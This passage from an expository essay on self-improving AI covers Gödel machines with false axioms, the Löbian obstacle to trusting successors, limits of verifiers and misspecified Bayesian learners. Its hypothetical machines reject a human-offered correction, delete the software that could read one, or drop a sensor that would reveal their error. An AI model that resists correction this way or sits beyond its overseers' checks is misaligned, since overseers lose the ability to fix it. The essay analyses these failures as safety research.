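Schmidhuber points out, however, that the machine may delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher, in environments where the best course is to repeat one rewarding action forever as fast as possible. An axiom that attaches no penalty to a rewarding motor command can describe such an environment. If the robot had deleted its searcher, an engineer who later noticed the worn arm could correct the axiom, but the robot would have no program to read it.

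This case can fairly be described as a mistake in stating the goal, since reward axioms *define* costs and the robot did what its designers asked. But the designers could also have got a fact wrong, for instance by including an environment axiom that the arm will last for a billion commands. The searcher would have relied on that axiom in the same way.

### A false axiom that an observation contradicts

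Observations, including any evidence against an axiom, enter the machine's proofs through an instruction called *state2theorem*, which reads a stretch of memory and adds a line to the proof recording what was there at a given step. Schmidhuber accepts such lines without further proof because the machine has already read the bits. The instruction is a bridging rule because it links symbols in the proofs to bits in memory, some of which come from sensors.

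Suppose bit 20 is 1 when the light sensor detects a flash, and bit 21 is 1 when the camera software labels the oven's contents as Food. The designers believed that only Metal sparks, so they included the environment axiom

$$\forall t\,\big(s_{21}(t)=1\ \rightarrow\ s_{20}(t)=0\big).$$

At step 5,000 a halved grape sparks. A proof technique reads the two bits and can continue as follows, where *G* is any statement whatever:

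1. Bit 21 was 1 and bit 20 was 1 at step 5,000. (Observation)
2. Bit 20 was 0 at step 5,000. (From the axiom and line 1)
3. Bit 20 was 1 at step 5,000, or *G*. (From line 1, because "A or B" follows from A)
4. Bit 20 was not 1 at step 5,000. (From line 2)
5. *G*. (From lines 3 and 4, because one of the two alternatives holds and it is not the first)

This is the standard derivation of an arbitrary statement from a contradiction in classical logic. Now let *G* be the target theorem for a program that fills the robot's software with zeros. Line 5 then has the required form, and if *t*<sub>1</sub> is still in the future, the robot erases itself. The searcher can find such a proof even after the flash has ended if the problem solver records its sensor readings, because the proof can use the hardware axioms to infer the spark from the record.

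From this moment the robot can prove that any possible rewrite is worth making, and also that it isn't. The *check* instruction looks only for a proof that the rewrite is worth making, so the contradiction removes the only barrier to changing the robot. The robot makes the first rewrite its search finds a proof for, and the search favours short proof techniques, whether or not the rewrite is good. A genuine proof about the future of a kitchen is likely to be very long, whereas the derivation above takes five lines. Since most short strings of bits are not useful programs, that first rewrite will most likely stop the robot from working.

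Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, warn of the same outcome for another reason. They study how an agent that changes itself only on proof should reason about its successors. If that reasoning is too weak, the agent cannot make obviously good changes, but if it is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent and the agent may make obviously bad ones. This inconsistency comes from the logic the designers chose. The grape example adds that a system could also start out consistent and become inconsistent through experience.

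### Possible repairs

Schmidhuber suggests replacing predictions of certainty with probabilities. If the axiom gives sparks from Food a probability of one in a million, a spark is unlikely but doesn't contradict the axiom, so the five-line proof fails. He thinks this may be the most realistic approach anyway, because physical hardware makes errors. The proof checker then has to handle statements that hold only with some probability.

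But even if observations no longer contradict the axiom after this repair, its probability can still be wrong. With the utilities used earlier, the microwave is worth 1 − 11*p*, where *p* is the chance of a spark, and the stove is worth 0.6. If *p* is one in a million, the robot can prove that microwaving grapes gains about 0.4 per portion over using the stove. If halved grapes actually spark half the time, microwaving them loses 5.1 per portion instead. Ten sparks in twenty runs would convince anyone that the figure was wrong, but they don't logically contradict it. If the axioms fix *p* at one in a million, the robot will still use that figure for the twenty-first run.

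The designers can avoid choosing a single value of *p* by putting many possible environments into the set *M*, for example one for every value from 0 to 1. If the target theorem requires the rewrite to be beneficial in every environment in *M*, the robot will never prove that the microwave is better, because a long run without sparks is always compatible with a high *p* and good luck. If the robot instead averages over *M*, treating all values of *p* as equally likely beforehand, its estimate of *p* after *n* runs without a spark is 1/(*n* + 2), which falls below the critical 3.6 per cent after 26 runs. However, this weighting is a new axiom, and it may be a poor one.

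A broad *M* also requires a lot of computation. Schmidhuber allows *M* to contain all computable distributions, but he describes Hutter's AIXI as intractable, especially when it considers that many. One of his alternatives is to assume that environments which are hard to compute are unlikely. This makes good prediction feasible, but it is another assumption about the world. Widening *M* will also not correct the false cost of a motor command, because *M* covers only the environment and that cost is in the reward axioms.

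Another possibility is to use a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not make everything provable. Many such logics reject the step from lines 3 and 4 to line 5, which would keep the robot from erasing itself because of a contradiction about a grape. However, ordinary mathematics uses this step constantly, so the robot would also lose some sound proofs of real improvements. The optimality theorem would need a new proof, since it assumes consistency. The robot would also still have the false axiom "Food never sparks", from which it could derive, without using the contradiction, that it should microwave grapes.

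A more modest measure is to search for contradictions before every switch. A short search would find the one about the grape, but no search of fixed length can rule out a contradiction that takes more steps to derive. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes arithmetic also cannot prove its own consistency. The search uses some of the machine's limited running time. If it finds a contradiction, the robot still cannot tell which axiom or sensor is at fault, so the safest response would be to stop all rewriting and call an engineer.

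The check also has to be somewhere the machine cannot modify. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* proves that if a program can modify all of its own source, some sequence of changes rewrites any given part of it, including any safety check. Unconditional protection therefore needs a boundary outside the program. A check in separate hardware, together with probabilistic axioms and a fairly broad *M*, would probably handle most cases like the grape. These measures would not help with the arm, because there the machine has no contradiction to find.

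### Improvements the machine cannot prove

Several of these repairs weaken the axioms or the logic, so the machine can prove less and may miss more improvements. The limits that Schmidhuber states also concern missed improvements, whereas a false axiom leads the machine to make bad changes. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. A realistic machine must also ignore those whose value it cannot prove within its time and memory. For some environments and utility functions, it never proves a target theorem. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) repeats these limits.

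Moser and colleagues show that such a machine must miss infinitely many improvements. They give a program a score of 1 if it stops with output 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. To prove that a new program is better than an old one, the machine has to prove that the old one scores 0, which may require proving that it runs forever. A procedure can list every improvement that a fixed proof system proves, but no procedure can list all the true ones. If the machine missed only finitely many, adding them to the list would make it complete, which is impossible.

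Schmidhuber reasonably replies to results like this that a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life and doesn't have to calculate utilities exactly. It may be easy to prove, for example, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment needed to install the change. He adds that if no proof of an improvement exists, people can't do much either. That is harder to accept, because engineers regularly adopt changes they have tested but could not prove to be improvements.

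### Can the machine correct its own axioms?

The axioms are part of the software, so the machine can rewrite them. Schmidhuber expects that it might do so to save time, adding theorems it has already derived or replacing some axioms with their consequences, but a consequence of a false axiom is no more reliable than the axiom. The machine may also change its utility function or the form of the target theorem, but only if the new version is provably better according to the old one. Schmidhuber sees this as a safeguard because it prevents the machine from adopting a bogus utility function that promises enormous rewards.

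The same rule can also keep the machine from correcting an error. Suppose someone offers the robot a corrected axiom, under which a motor command reduces reward by 2. If it adopted that axiom, it would stop issuing the extra command. Its present axioms imply that stopping would lose 1 unit of reward per step, or 1,000 over 1,000 steps, so as long as those axioms are consistent, it cannot prove that the correction would increase its reward. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version of the machine, which accepts a change if it can prove that the change does no harm. That version could drop a false axiom that made no difference to its plans, but it could also adopt such an axiom for the same reason.

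A Gödel machine can learn by experiment, and Schmidhuber expects it to rewrite its problem solver to run experiments whenever the information is worth the effort. But information has value only where the axioms leave a question open. If an axiom sets the cost of a motor command to 0, the robot can prove that measuring the wear on its arm would waste time, because the result could not change any decision.

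Suppose the designers had instead written that the cost is either 0 or 2, with equal probability. The extra command then has an expected value of 1 − 1 = 0 per step, so without more information it makes no difference whether the robot issues it. If the robot measures the wear first, it can issue the command only if the cost is 0. It then has an even chance of gaining 1 per step, which averages 500 over 1,000 steps. Given a wear sensor, the same machine with the same searcher could prove that it should use the sensor. A false axiom that fixes the cost in advance removes this reason to measure, so the error stays in place even when no part of the software is locked.

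### Attempts to build one

*A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) moved from theory towards working code. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink, then a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, described Sleight, a programming system he had written in which running code can inspect and change its own variables and pending function calls. On a desktop computer, it offered about 50 million opportunities per second to pause and do so. According to the interview, he considered that part of the problem solved.

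Steunebrink was still working on how to describe the system's rules of operation inside a program it was running. He saw a possible obstacle in Löb's theorem, which limits what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. He also did not know how well automated provers would handle proofs about running code that included the prover itself. He warned that once an agent has modified its own software, "there may be no way back". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* still describes the Gödel machine as notoriously difficult to implement. Automated provers are far stronger than in 2013, which removes part of the difficulty. The improvement also makes the choice of axioms more important, because a stronger prover will derive the consequences of a false axiom sooner.

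By 2016 Steunebrink had turned to a different approach, partly because of the problem of false premises. In a project summary included in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016), he objected that proofs depend on idealised assumptions that describe the real world inaccurately and incompletely. Designers cannot foresee every environment an agent will meet, so a proof made for one setting may not apply in the next. He also thought that finding a self-change worth proving would take either tremendous foresight or an impossibly long search.

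His alternative was to let a system make many very small, tentative, reversible changes and keep those that experience supports. Steunebrink (2017), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that such changes need no proofs in advance, and cites an existing system, AERA, as an implementation. Schmidhuber had used a related method before the Gödel machine, in which a learner periodically undid any self-change that had not been followed by faster growth in reward. He regards the Gödel machine as much more powerful in theory. He argues that testing a way of life can take a whole life, whereas a proof may predict the result much sooner.

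For the worn arm, the choice between proofs and tests matters less than what the robot can sense. If the damage reduced the reward the robot receives, a learner that reviewed its changes every 100 steps could undo the extra motor command after losing 100 units instead of 1,000. If no input reflects the damage, testing will lead the robot to accept the change, just as the proof did.

Recent designs have mostly moved towards tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark results in place of proofs, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) keep a formal standard of evidence but replace the proof of each change with a statistical certificate that it improves a specified measure of performance. They also limit the risk of error over the whole sequence of changes. They acknowledge that this guarantee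 is weaker than a proof, but it allows observations to count against a change even when no axiom is false. However, the certificate covers only the measure that the designers specified, so the extra motor command will pass if they count hot meals and leave out wear on the arm.

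## Can a system with fixed axioms trust its successors?

A machine that acts only on proofs can do harm if one of its axioms is false. Even if every axiom is true, it can get stuck when its successor will also act on proofs, because it must decide whether to rely on proofs that nobody has found yet. If both versions use the same axioms, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that the machine can't prove in general that whatever its successor proves is true.

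### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms together with rules of inference. Suppose it includes basic arithmetic and a computer can check its proofs. Write □φ for "T has a proof of φ". Then □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, φ is so. If the axioms are true, this holds for every φ, and one might expect T to prove it. Löb's theorem is that T proves it only for statements that T proves anyway:

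$$\text{if } T\vdash \Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi,\ \text{ then } T\vdash\varphi,$$

where ⊢ means "proves". In the terms of *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a proof system cannot trust itself about a statement unless it already knows the answer.

To see why, let φ be "the gold-rimmed mug is safe to heat", and suppose T proves □φ → φ. Arithmetic makes it possible to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, the mug is safe". The following argument then works inside T:

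1. If T proves L, then T proves "if T proves L, the mug is safe". (L is equivalent to the quoted sentence)
2. If T proves L, then T proves that it proves L. (A computer can check the proof, and T can express the check)
3. If T proves L, then T proves that the mug is safe. (From lines 1 and 2)
4. If T proves L, then the mug is safe. (From line 3 and the assumption □φ → φ)
5. L. (Line 4 is equivalent to L)
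6. T proves L. (Lines 1 to 5 are the proof)
7. The mug is safe. (From lines 4 and 6)

The same argument works for a statement about foil, or for the statement that 0 equals 1, because it uses no facts about mugs. A theory that proves □φ → φ for every φ therefore proves every statement, and is inconsistent.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked out what this means for a system that builds its own successors. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

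Suppose the kitchen robot takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. Someone proposes a successor that follows the same rule with the same T, but searches for proofs ten times as fast. Building it is also an action, so the robot must first prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. From the successor's code, it can prove for every action *b* that

$$\text{the successor does } b\ \rightarrow\ \Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b).$$

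But it needs Safe(*b*) on the right, not □Safe(*b*). The missing step is □Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*), which, by Löb's theorem, T proves only for actions it already proves safe.

Suppose T proves that heating foil is unsafe. To be sure that its successor won't heat foil, the robot must prove in T that T contains no proof that heating foil is safe. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so proving that there is any statement T doesn't prove would also prove that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. The robot therefore cannot approve its faster successor, though an engineer who believes the same axioms would do so at once.

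If the robot could work out what its successor will do in each situation and check those actions one by one, it would hardly need the successor. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares use the title term for reasoning about future versions that may be far more intelligent than the reasoner. Such reasoning has to start from general features of the successor, for instance that it acts only on valid proofs, and the Löbian obstacle blocks this kind of argument.

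The designers could avoid the problem by adding a rule that lets the robot build any successor that acts only on proofs in T and keeps the same rule. If people are right that T is true, every version in the chain is safe. The robot then relies on human judgement rather than its own proof, and no later version can improve its logic. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about this line of research, would accept some kind of "fixed meta level" if the AI under it could still become very powerful. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, however, wanted an agent that can justify its successors by its own reasoning.

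### A countdown

The simplest way for a system to trust its successors is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T<sub>0</sub> be the original theory, and let each T<sub>n+1</sub> consist of T<sub>n</sub> plus axioms stating that whatever T<sub>n</sub> proves is true. A system that uses T<sub>n+1</sub> can then trust a successor that uses T<sub>n</sub>. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because no theory in the series proves its own soundness.

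A robot that uses T<sub>100</sub> can approve a successor that uses T<sub>99</sub>, which can approve one that uses T<sub>98</sub>, and so on down to T<sub>0</sub>. The robot with T<sub>0</sub> can't approve a successor that acts on proofs in T<sub>0</sub>, so the chain ends after 100 successors, or a little over three months at one self-change a day. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help. A robot whose theory includes every T<sub>n</sub> can approve a successor at any finite level, but it has to choose one, perhaps a million, and the countdown starts from there. There are larger infinite numbers to start from, but every descending sequence of them also ends.

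Each generation also loses some theorems. In the Hydra game, a player cuts heads off a monster that grows new ones by fixed rules. Standard arithmetic can prove, for each height separately, that the player always beats a monster of that height. It cannot prove the single statement that the player wins at every height, but it can with the extra axioms of the next level up.

A kitchen robot could do without that theorem, and its designers could easily start at level one billion, so the countdown may be a smaller problem in practice than it looks. But the axioms are no longer fixed, since every successor has fewer than its parent, and no successor can ever move to a stronger theory.

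### Keeping the same strength in every generation

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for chains of theories that need not end. One idea is to reverse the order, so that T<sub>0</sub> can prove that any given statement is true if T<sub>1</sub> proves it, T<sub>1</sub> can do the same for T<sub>2</sub>, and so on upwards. In its plain form this fails. The theories differ only in their numbering, so adding one to every theory index in a T<sub>0</sub> proof turns it into a T<sub>1</sub> proof. T<sub>0</sub> can prove this, so it can also prove that any given statement is true if T<sub>0</sub> itself proves it. By Löb's theorem, T<sub>0</sub> is then inconsistent.

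In their repair, T<sub>n</sub> accepts proofs from T<sub>n+1</sub> only if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. T<sub>0</sub> can check this condition for any particular *n* but cannot prove it for all *n* at once, so it can no longer shift its proofs upwards. The resulting theories are consistent, and the chain can continue forever.

T<sub>0</sub> can prove that if the condition held for every *n*, the shift would succeed and T<sub>0</sub> would be inconsistent. It therefore proves that some *n* encodes a contradiction, which means that set theory is inconsistent. Mathematicians have good reason to think this is false. The robot would thus gain the ability to trust its successors by accepting a consistent theory with a false theorem, which is the same condition that made the Gödel machine go wrong.

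Their other construction uses a single theory, T<sub>κ</sub>, for all generations. The symbol κ stands for a natural number about which the theory contains no information, and the new axioms have the form

$$\kappa>0\ \rightarrow\ \big(\Box_{T_\kappa}\varphi(\kappa)\rightarrow\varphi(\kappa-1)\big).$$

If the successor proves that an action is safe for the next κ steps, the robot can conclude that it is safe for the next κ − 1, provided κ is above zero. The theory is consistent whatever number κ stands for, so people outside the system can take κ to be as large as they like. But the robot proves safety only for a limited time whose length it doesn't know. It is also unclear what κ would mean to a robot planning a meal.

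Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers these constructions clever but nonstandard. His own systems add a notion of "assertible" to arithmetic, with a logic weaker than classical logic, and can verify their own soundness in terms of that notion. He explains that delegation is demanding because the robot can accept one judgement by another agent by endorsing only that judgement, but to let the agent act freely it has to endorse every judgement the agent might ever make. He adds that the same problem arises for a machine considering a change to its own code, since it cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it uses before the change.

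Weaver also mentions a much simpler arrangement, in which the second agent proves theorems but never acts. The old robot can check each proof itself before it acts, so it doesn't need to trust the prover. This seems a good design for many purposes. But it works only if the old robot stays in charge, and the better prover's discoveries can be used only as fast as the old robot can check them.

Replacing proof with a looser notion of belief does not by itself remove the obstacle. The seven-line argument uses three properties of □: T proves the consequences of what it proves, when it proves something it also proves that it has done so, and whatever it derives counts as proved. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy face the same obstacle once they allow self-referential sentences. The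 paper offers two new logics that avoid it. Any such logic must block some step of the argument, so an agent that uses it cannot use a form of reasoning that the standard logics allow.

### An attempt in a proof assistant

Ramana Kumar, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, led a project to turn part of this theory into working code. His team chose "model polymorphism". Like the approach with κ, it has an agent prove an action safe for some number of steps that the proof system treats as unknown. They used a proof assistant, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. They aimed to prove a theorem about agents in Botworld, a simulated environment in which they could verify all the details.

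In an interview with Creighton (2019), *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, Kumar described a theorem about several steps of self-reflection as a massive undertaking. The team built much of the infrastructure and learned more about what the theorem and a prototype agent would require. A reviewer for the funder Open Philanthropy had noted that earlier work on the same approach described a proof system inside the proof assistant but apparently did not include a runnable checker for its proofs, which a self-updating program would need. Today's AI provers could probably do much of this work quickly, but they would not change what the robot can prove about κ.

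### Trust based on expected utility

An agent that weighs probabilities can estimate how likely its successor's proofs are to be correct and compare the risk with the benefit, so it does not need a proof that they are all correct. The construction in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, for example, requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that some such agents would.

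In their definition, an earlier version of an agent trusts a later one if, given a specified set of possible modifications, the earlier version does not prefer to modify the later one. A set of properties *tiles* if earlier versions trust later ones when the possible modifications include some that would remove those properties. Tiling is therefore a kind of stability, which an agent can have whether its goal is good or bad.

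The agents in their theorems follow *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. A policy π assigns an action to every possible observation, *p* is the agent's prior and *u* its utility function. The later version of the theory, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,E_p\big[u\mid\text{my policy is }\pi\big].$$

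Suppose one policy has the robot rewrite itself at breakfast so that it will use the stove at dinner. Another has it only pretend to rewrite itself, then use the stove at dinner anyway. An observer would see no difference, so the two policies have the same *effective* behaviour. *Policy Fairness* is the assumption that policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy then has an equally good counterpart that doesn't self-modify. This proves the simplest theorem, which is that under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy.

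Some such assumption is necessary, because an environment that punished agents for keeping their properties could make any agent want to change. But Policy Fairness also excludes common reasons for self-improvement. Under this assumption, a rewrite that halves the robot's electricity bill has no value if it leaves every decision the same. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the theorem for another reason. A single calculation determines everything the agent will ever do, so no version has to trust another, and this calculation would be infeasible for a powerful agent.

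The earlier version, UDT 1.0, makes a separate choice for each observation *o*:

$$\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_{a}\,E_p\big[u\mid\text{I do }a\text{ when I observe }o\big].$$

This can lead an agent to coordinate its own choices poorly. For example, suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second round. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4. It chooses red, and by the same reasoning it may do so both times. Green twice would pay double, so the agent has a reason to rewrite itself.

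*Policy Coordination* is the assumption that such traps do not occur. If a policy π is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy π*, then for every observation *o*,

$$E_p\big[u\mid\text{I do }\pi(o)\text{ at }o\big]\ \ge\ E_p\big[u\mid\text{I do }\pi^*(o)\text{ at }o\big].$$

The button example violates Policy Coordination because "green twice" is the better policy, even though green looks worse at each choice. If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination both hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did at some observation. Policy Fairness implies that the counterpart policy without self-modification is as good overall as the actual policy. Policy Coordination then implies that the counterpart's action at that observation is at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference.

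Demski and colleagues criticise their own proof because the agent's trust in itself follows almost directly from the assumption that its decisions are good. They give another theorem in which the agent knows how it makes decisions but not which ones it will make, as Vingean reflection requires. However, this theorem allows each self-change to alter the agent's response to only one observation. The agent also has to know the value of its best action before it knows which action that is. And an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, which could be almost arbitrary in a real machine that hasn't yet had time to think.

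The larger limitation for a self-improving system whose ontology may change is that these theorems use one prior *p* and one utility function *u* throughout. They cover self-changes that alter which action the agent takes after an observation, but not changes to *p*, *u* or the set of possible observations. The agent judges every later version by its current probabilities and goals. The theorems therefore show stability under one description of the world, and do not cover a successor that describes the kitchen in terms of electric fields.

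Stability can even preserve a mistake. Suppose the robot's prior rules out sparks from food, and a proposed successor warms all grapes on the stove. The robot estimates that each portion is worth 0.6 on the stove and 1 in the microwave, so it would prefer to change the successor back. Seeing a grape spark may not help, because an updateless agent weighs its responses by the prior. The prior gave that observation a probability of zero, so the robot's responses to it ordinarily add nothing to expected utility and all count as equally good.

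### What a fixed verifier cannot certify

A designer might instead have a separate program, or gate, decide whether to accept each proposed successor. Moser and colleagues show that no such gate can always reach a verdict and accept all improvements and nothing else. Their proof constructs a candidate program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The result holds even if the gate chooses at random or its code is hidden, because the candidate exists whether or not anyone can find it. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person.

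Time limits restore a weaker guarantee. If the gate considers a fixed number of candidates and gives each a fixed number of steps, it can run them all and compare their scores exactly. A candidate that tried to run the gate inside itself would run out of time. But the guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence in which the first program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for any to count. Each successor solves one more task within the limit and loses the ability to solve another. After five accepted changes, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can actually solve has fallen from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

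Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit that depends on how much information a case contains. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(*x*) of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Here *x* encodes an input, the system's output and a policy that the output must satisfy, and P(*x*) means that it does. Hasan proves that for any sound theory whose proofs a computer can list, once *n* is large enough, the theory cannot prove any statement of the form

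$$P(x)\ \wedge\ K(x)>n.$$

The reason is that a short program could search the theory's proofs for such a statement and print the *x* it mentions. Suppose this program takes 10,000 bits, plus a few dozen to write down *n*. If *n* is a million, the program would print a string that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can print.

Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant cases above any given level of complexity. That does not follow, because the theory may still prove that *x* complies even though it cannot prove that *x* is complex. Suppose the policy is that the microwave stays off, the input is a photograph with millions of random pixels, and the output is "stay off". A verifier can confirm compliance by reading the output, however complex the photograph is. Hasan's recommendation to attach a proof to each case is sensible, but it works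 only where the proofs exist.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) studies whether a program stays safe when it modifies itself. He represents self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into its successor. He assumes that safety depends only on what a program does, and that programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike. He also assumes that some safe program has an unsafe successor, and that a program that never produces an answer is unsafe and has an unsafe successor. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), by which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or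 none do.

He also claims that no algorithm can tell whether a program *already known to be safe* will stay safe, and that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate. His example contradicts the first claim. It defines a program as safe if it answers every input, and the self-change removes every answer except the one to input 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right every time.

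These theorems concern procedures that must give the right answer for all programs. A robot can reject a successor it cannot certify and wait for one that is easier to check. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem need not apply if designers restrict the system to a small set of permitted changes, though the system then loses some of its capacity to improve. The designers might prove that the kitchen robot is safe with any heating time between one and three minutes, and let it change only that time. It could keep adjusting the time for as long as it runs, and one proof would cover every version. The Löbian obstacle would not arise either, because no version would act on new proofs of its own.

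## What does a learner conclude when the truth lies outside its ontology?

A robot that may change only its heating time still has to learn which times work best, and it interprets its experience in the ontology it started with. If that ontology is misspecified, the true hypothesis has probability zero, and no evidence can raise that probability. The robot still learns, but it moves towards one of the hypotheses it has, often until it is almost certain of it.

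### A coin and two hypotheses

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.45, and a learner's ontology has only two kinds of coin, one with a probability of 0.2 and one with 0.6. The learner starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = ½. A typical run of 100 tosses has 45 heads and 55 tails, so the odds become

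$$3^{45}\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{55}\approx 82{,}000 \text{ to } 1.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence explains this number. In nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, the divergences of the two hypotheses from the truth are

$$D(0.45\,\|\,0.2)=0.45\ln\tfrac{0.45}{0.2}+0.55\ln\tfrac{0.55}{0.8}\approx 0.159,$$

$$D(0.45\,\|\,0.6)=0.45\ln\tfrac{0.45}{0.6}+0.55\ln\tfrac{0.55}{0.4}\approx 0.046.$$

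The difference, about 0.113, is how much one toss adds on average to the logarithm of the odds. A hundred tosses add about 11.3 on average, which multiplies the odds by *e*<sup>11.3</sup>, or roughly 80,000. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the general argument that an agent considering only A and B when the truth is C becomes certain of whichever has the smaller divergence from C.

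Individual runs vary a lot, because replacing one tail with a head multiplies the odds by six. But with more evidence, the learner becomes more reliably certain of a false hypothesis. About one run in ten still favours 0.2 after 100 tosses, and fewer than one in 10,000 do after 1,000.

Now someone offers the learner an even bet on heads at £1 a toss. It expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = £0.20 a toss, so it accepts, but it loses £0.10 a toss on average. A learner that believed the rejected hypothesis, 0.2, would have refused the bet, or bet on tails and gained £0.10 a toss on average. The divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts, but doesn't account for the stakes of a decision.

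### When belief settles, and when it doesn't

The general result goes back to Berk (1966), who showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, belief eventually concentrates on a set of hypotheses he called the asymptotic carrier. If the learner's model is correct, this set contains only the truth. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) states the theorem in the form economists now use. If the learner's own choices do not affect the data, belief concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for classes of hypotheses too rich to describe with a finite list of numbers.

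When the model is wrong, the carrier may contain several hypotheses, and Berk gave an example in which belief never settles among them. This can happen with a fair coin if the learner considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of heads, since both are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.75 by three and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails. A lead of ten is common after 100 tosses and gives odds of 59,049 to 1. But the lead will keep switching between heads and tails, so the learner will be nearly sure of 0.75 at some times and nearly sure of 0.25 at others.

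A Bayesian learner can fail to settle on the closest hypothesis even when there is only one. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) had a Bayesian learner fit a curve to points. In one version, the learner could choose polynomials of degree 0 to 50, and its model assumed that random errors were equally large everywhere. About half the data points were scattered around the flat line *y* = 0, and the other half lay exactly at (0, 0). The flat line was one of the available hypotheses, had substantial prior probability, had the smallest divergence from the truth and gave the best predictions. Yet as the data accumulated, the learner moved to more and more complicated curves and predicted badly.

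The false assumption about the errors caused this. When Grünwald and van Ommen changed the data so that the errors were equally large everywhere, the same learner did very well. Their explanation is that a Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted mixture of its hypotheses, and a mixture can behave differently from every one of its members. Here, many curves that agree near zero and disagree elsewhere can together imitate errors that vary in size, which no single curve in the class can do. This gave the mixture an advantage, although the learner's best guess at *y* got worse. The theorems that guarantee concentration require stronger conditions when the model is wrong, and this example does not satisfy those conditions.

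A robot's actions also determine much of its data. Suppose it can give Metal only a single spark rate. The closest rate is low if it has mostly heated smooth spoons and high if it has mostly heated crumpled foil. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that belief roughly concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth when weighted by how often the agent has taken each action. The belief then influences the next action. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) describes the states in which such a loop can settle. It notes that beliefs can remain wrong even if the agent never stops experimenting, so telling the robot to explore more does not make up for a missing category.

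### How an error becomes frozen

Self-improvement can make a wrong belief permanent. After 100 typical tosses, the coin learner gives the 0.2 hypothesis a probability of about 1 in 82,000. Suppose it is deciding whether to keep paying for the sensor that reads the coin during the next 1,000 bets. The sensor is useful only if its readings might lead the learner to stop betting on heads. The learner believes stopping would help only if the 0.2 hypothesis were true, in which case betting on heads would lose £0.60 a toss, or £600 in total. It therefore values the sensor at no more than £600/82,000, which is less than a penny. The learner removes the sensor, keeps betting on heads, and loses about £100.

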